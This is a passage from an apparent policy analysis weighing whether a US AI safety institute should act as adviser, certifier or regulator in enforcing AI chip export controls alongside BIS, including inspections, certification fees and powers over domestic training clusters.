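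The Malaysian government could also refuse the inspection. BIS could still block later sales because the buyer had violated its licence conditions, but it would not know whether the chips were stolen or broken. An agreement on inspections with Malaysia before the first shipment would avoid a dispute when inspectors need to act quickly.

In this example, the institute does most of the technical work without needing the power to punish anyone. But BIS may be slow to act on a referral, as it was with Megaspeed. Congress could require BIS to answer each referral in writing within 30 days.

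### Adviser, certifier or regulator

The five tasks can be combined in three main ways.

| | Adviser | Certifier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Writes standards and helps BIS with technical questions | Also certifies chips; could keep the register | Carries out all five tasks |
| New law | Not essential | A BIS rule for certificates; a reporting law for the register | A statute covering entry, orders, fines and appeals |
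| Staff | A small specialist team | Reviewers and analysts, supported by private laboratories | Reviewers, analysts, inspectors and lawyers |
| Risk to voluntary model testing | Low | Moderate if it handles developers' records | High |
| Main weakness | BIS and companies can ignore its advice | Depends on BIS to act against violations | Conflicting roles and a slow, expensive start |

An advisory role is the easiest to create and would suit CAISI's present size. CAISI's engineers could write tests for location checks, examine suspicious results and accompany BIS inspectors. But advice is easy to suppress, particularly when the adviser and the export authority answer to the same cabinet secretary. Publishing the institute's standards and general findings would make its advice harder to suppress.

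Certification would give the institute more influence, because companies would need its approval to get easier access to export markets. It would also draw on an institute's main strength, testing technical claims. The main danger is that BIS could trust a chip with weak security because it has a certificate. Certificates that expire soon, compulsory reports of tampering and regular test attacks by independent researchers would reduce that danger.

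Companies' fees could pay for some of the extra staff. ArcaMax reports that an earlier House draft would have funded CAISI partly from fees for licensing the private organisations that check AI developers. Chip certification could use the same method, but the fees should not depend on whether a product passes. Otherwise, the institute would have a financial reason to approve it.

For export enforcement, a certifier working with BIS looks better than a new regulator. BIS already has powers over licences, inspections and fines, and a second body with the same powers would leave companies unsure which one to obey. But this choice depends on BIS getting enough staff to use those powers.

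The case for a new regulator is stronger inside the United States, where BIS cannot stop a lawful chip owner from training a dangerous model. A regulator would need the power to inspect large clusters and halt training runs. It could use an institute's standards and test results without being part of the institute. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach for models. To extend it to hardware, Congress would have to add duties for data-centre owners and a right to inspect their sites.
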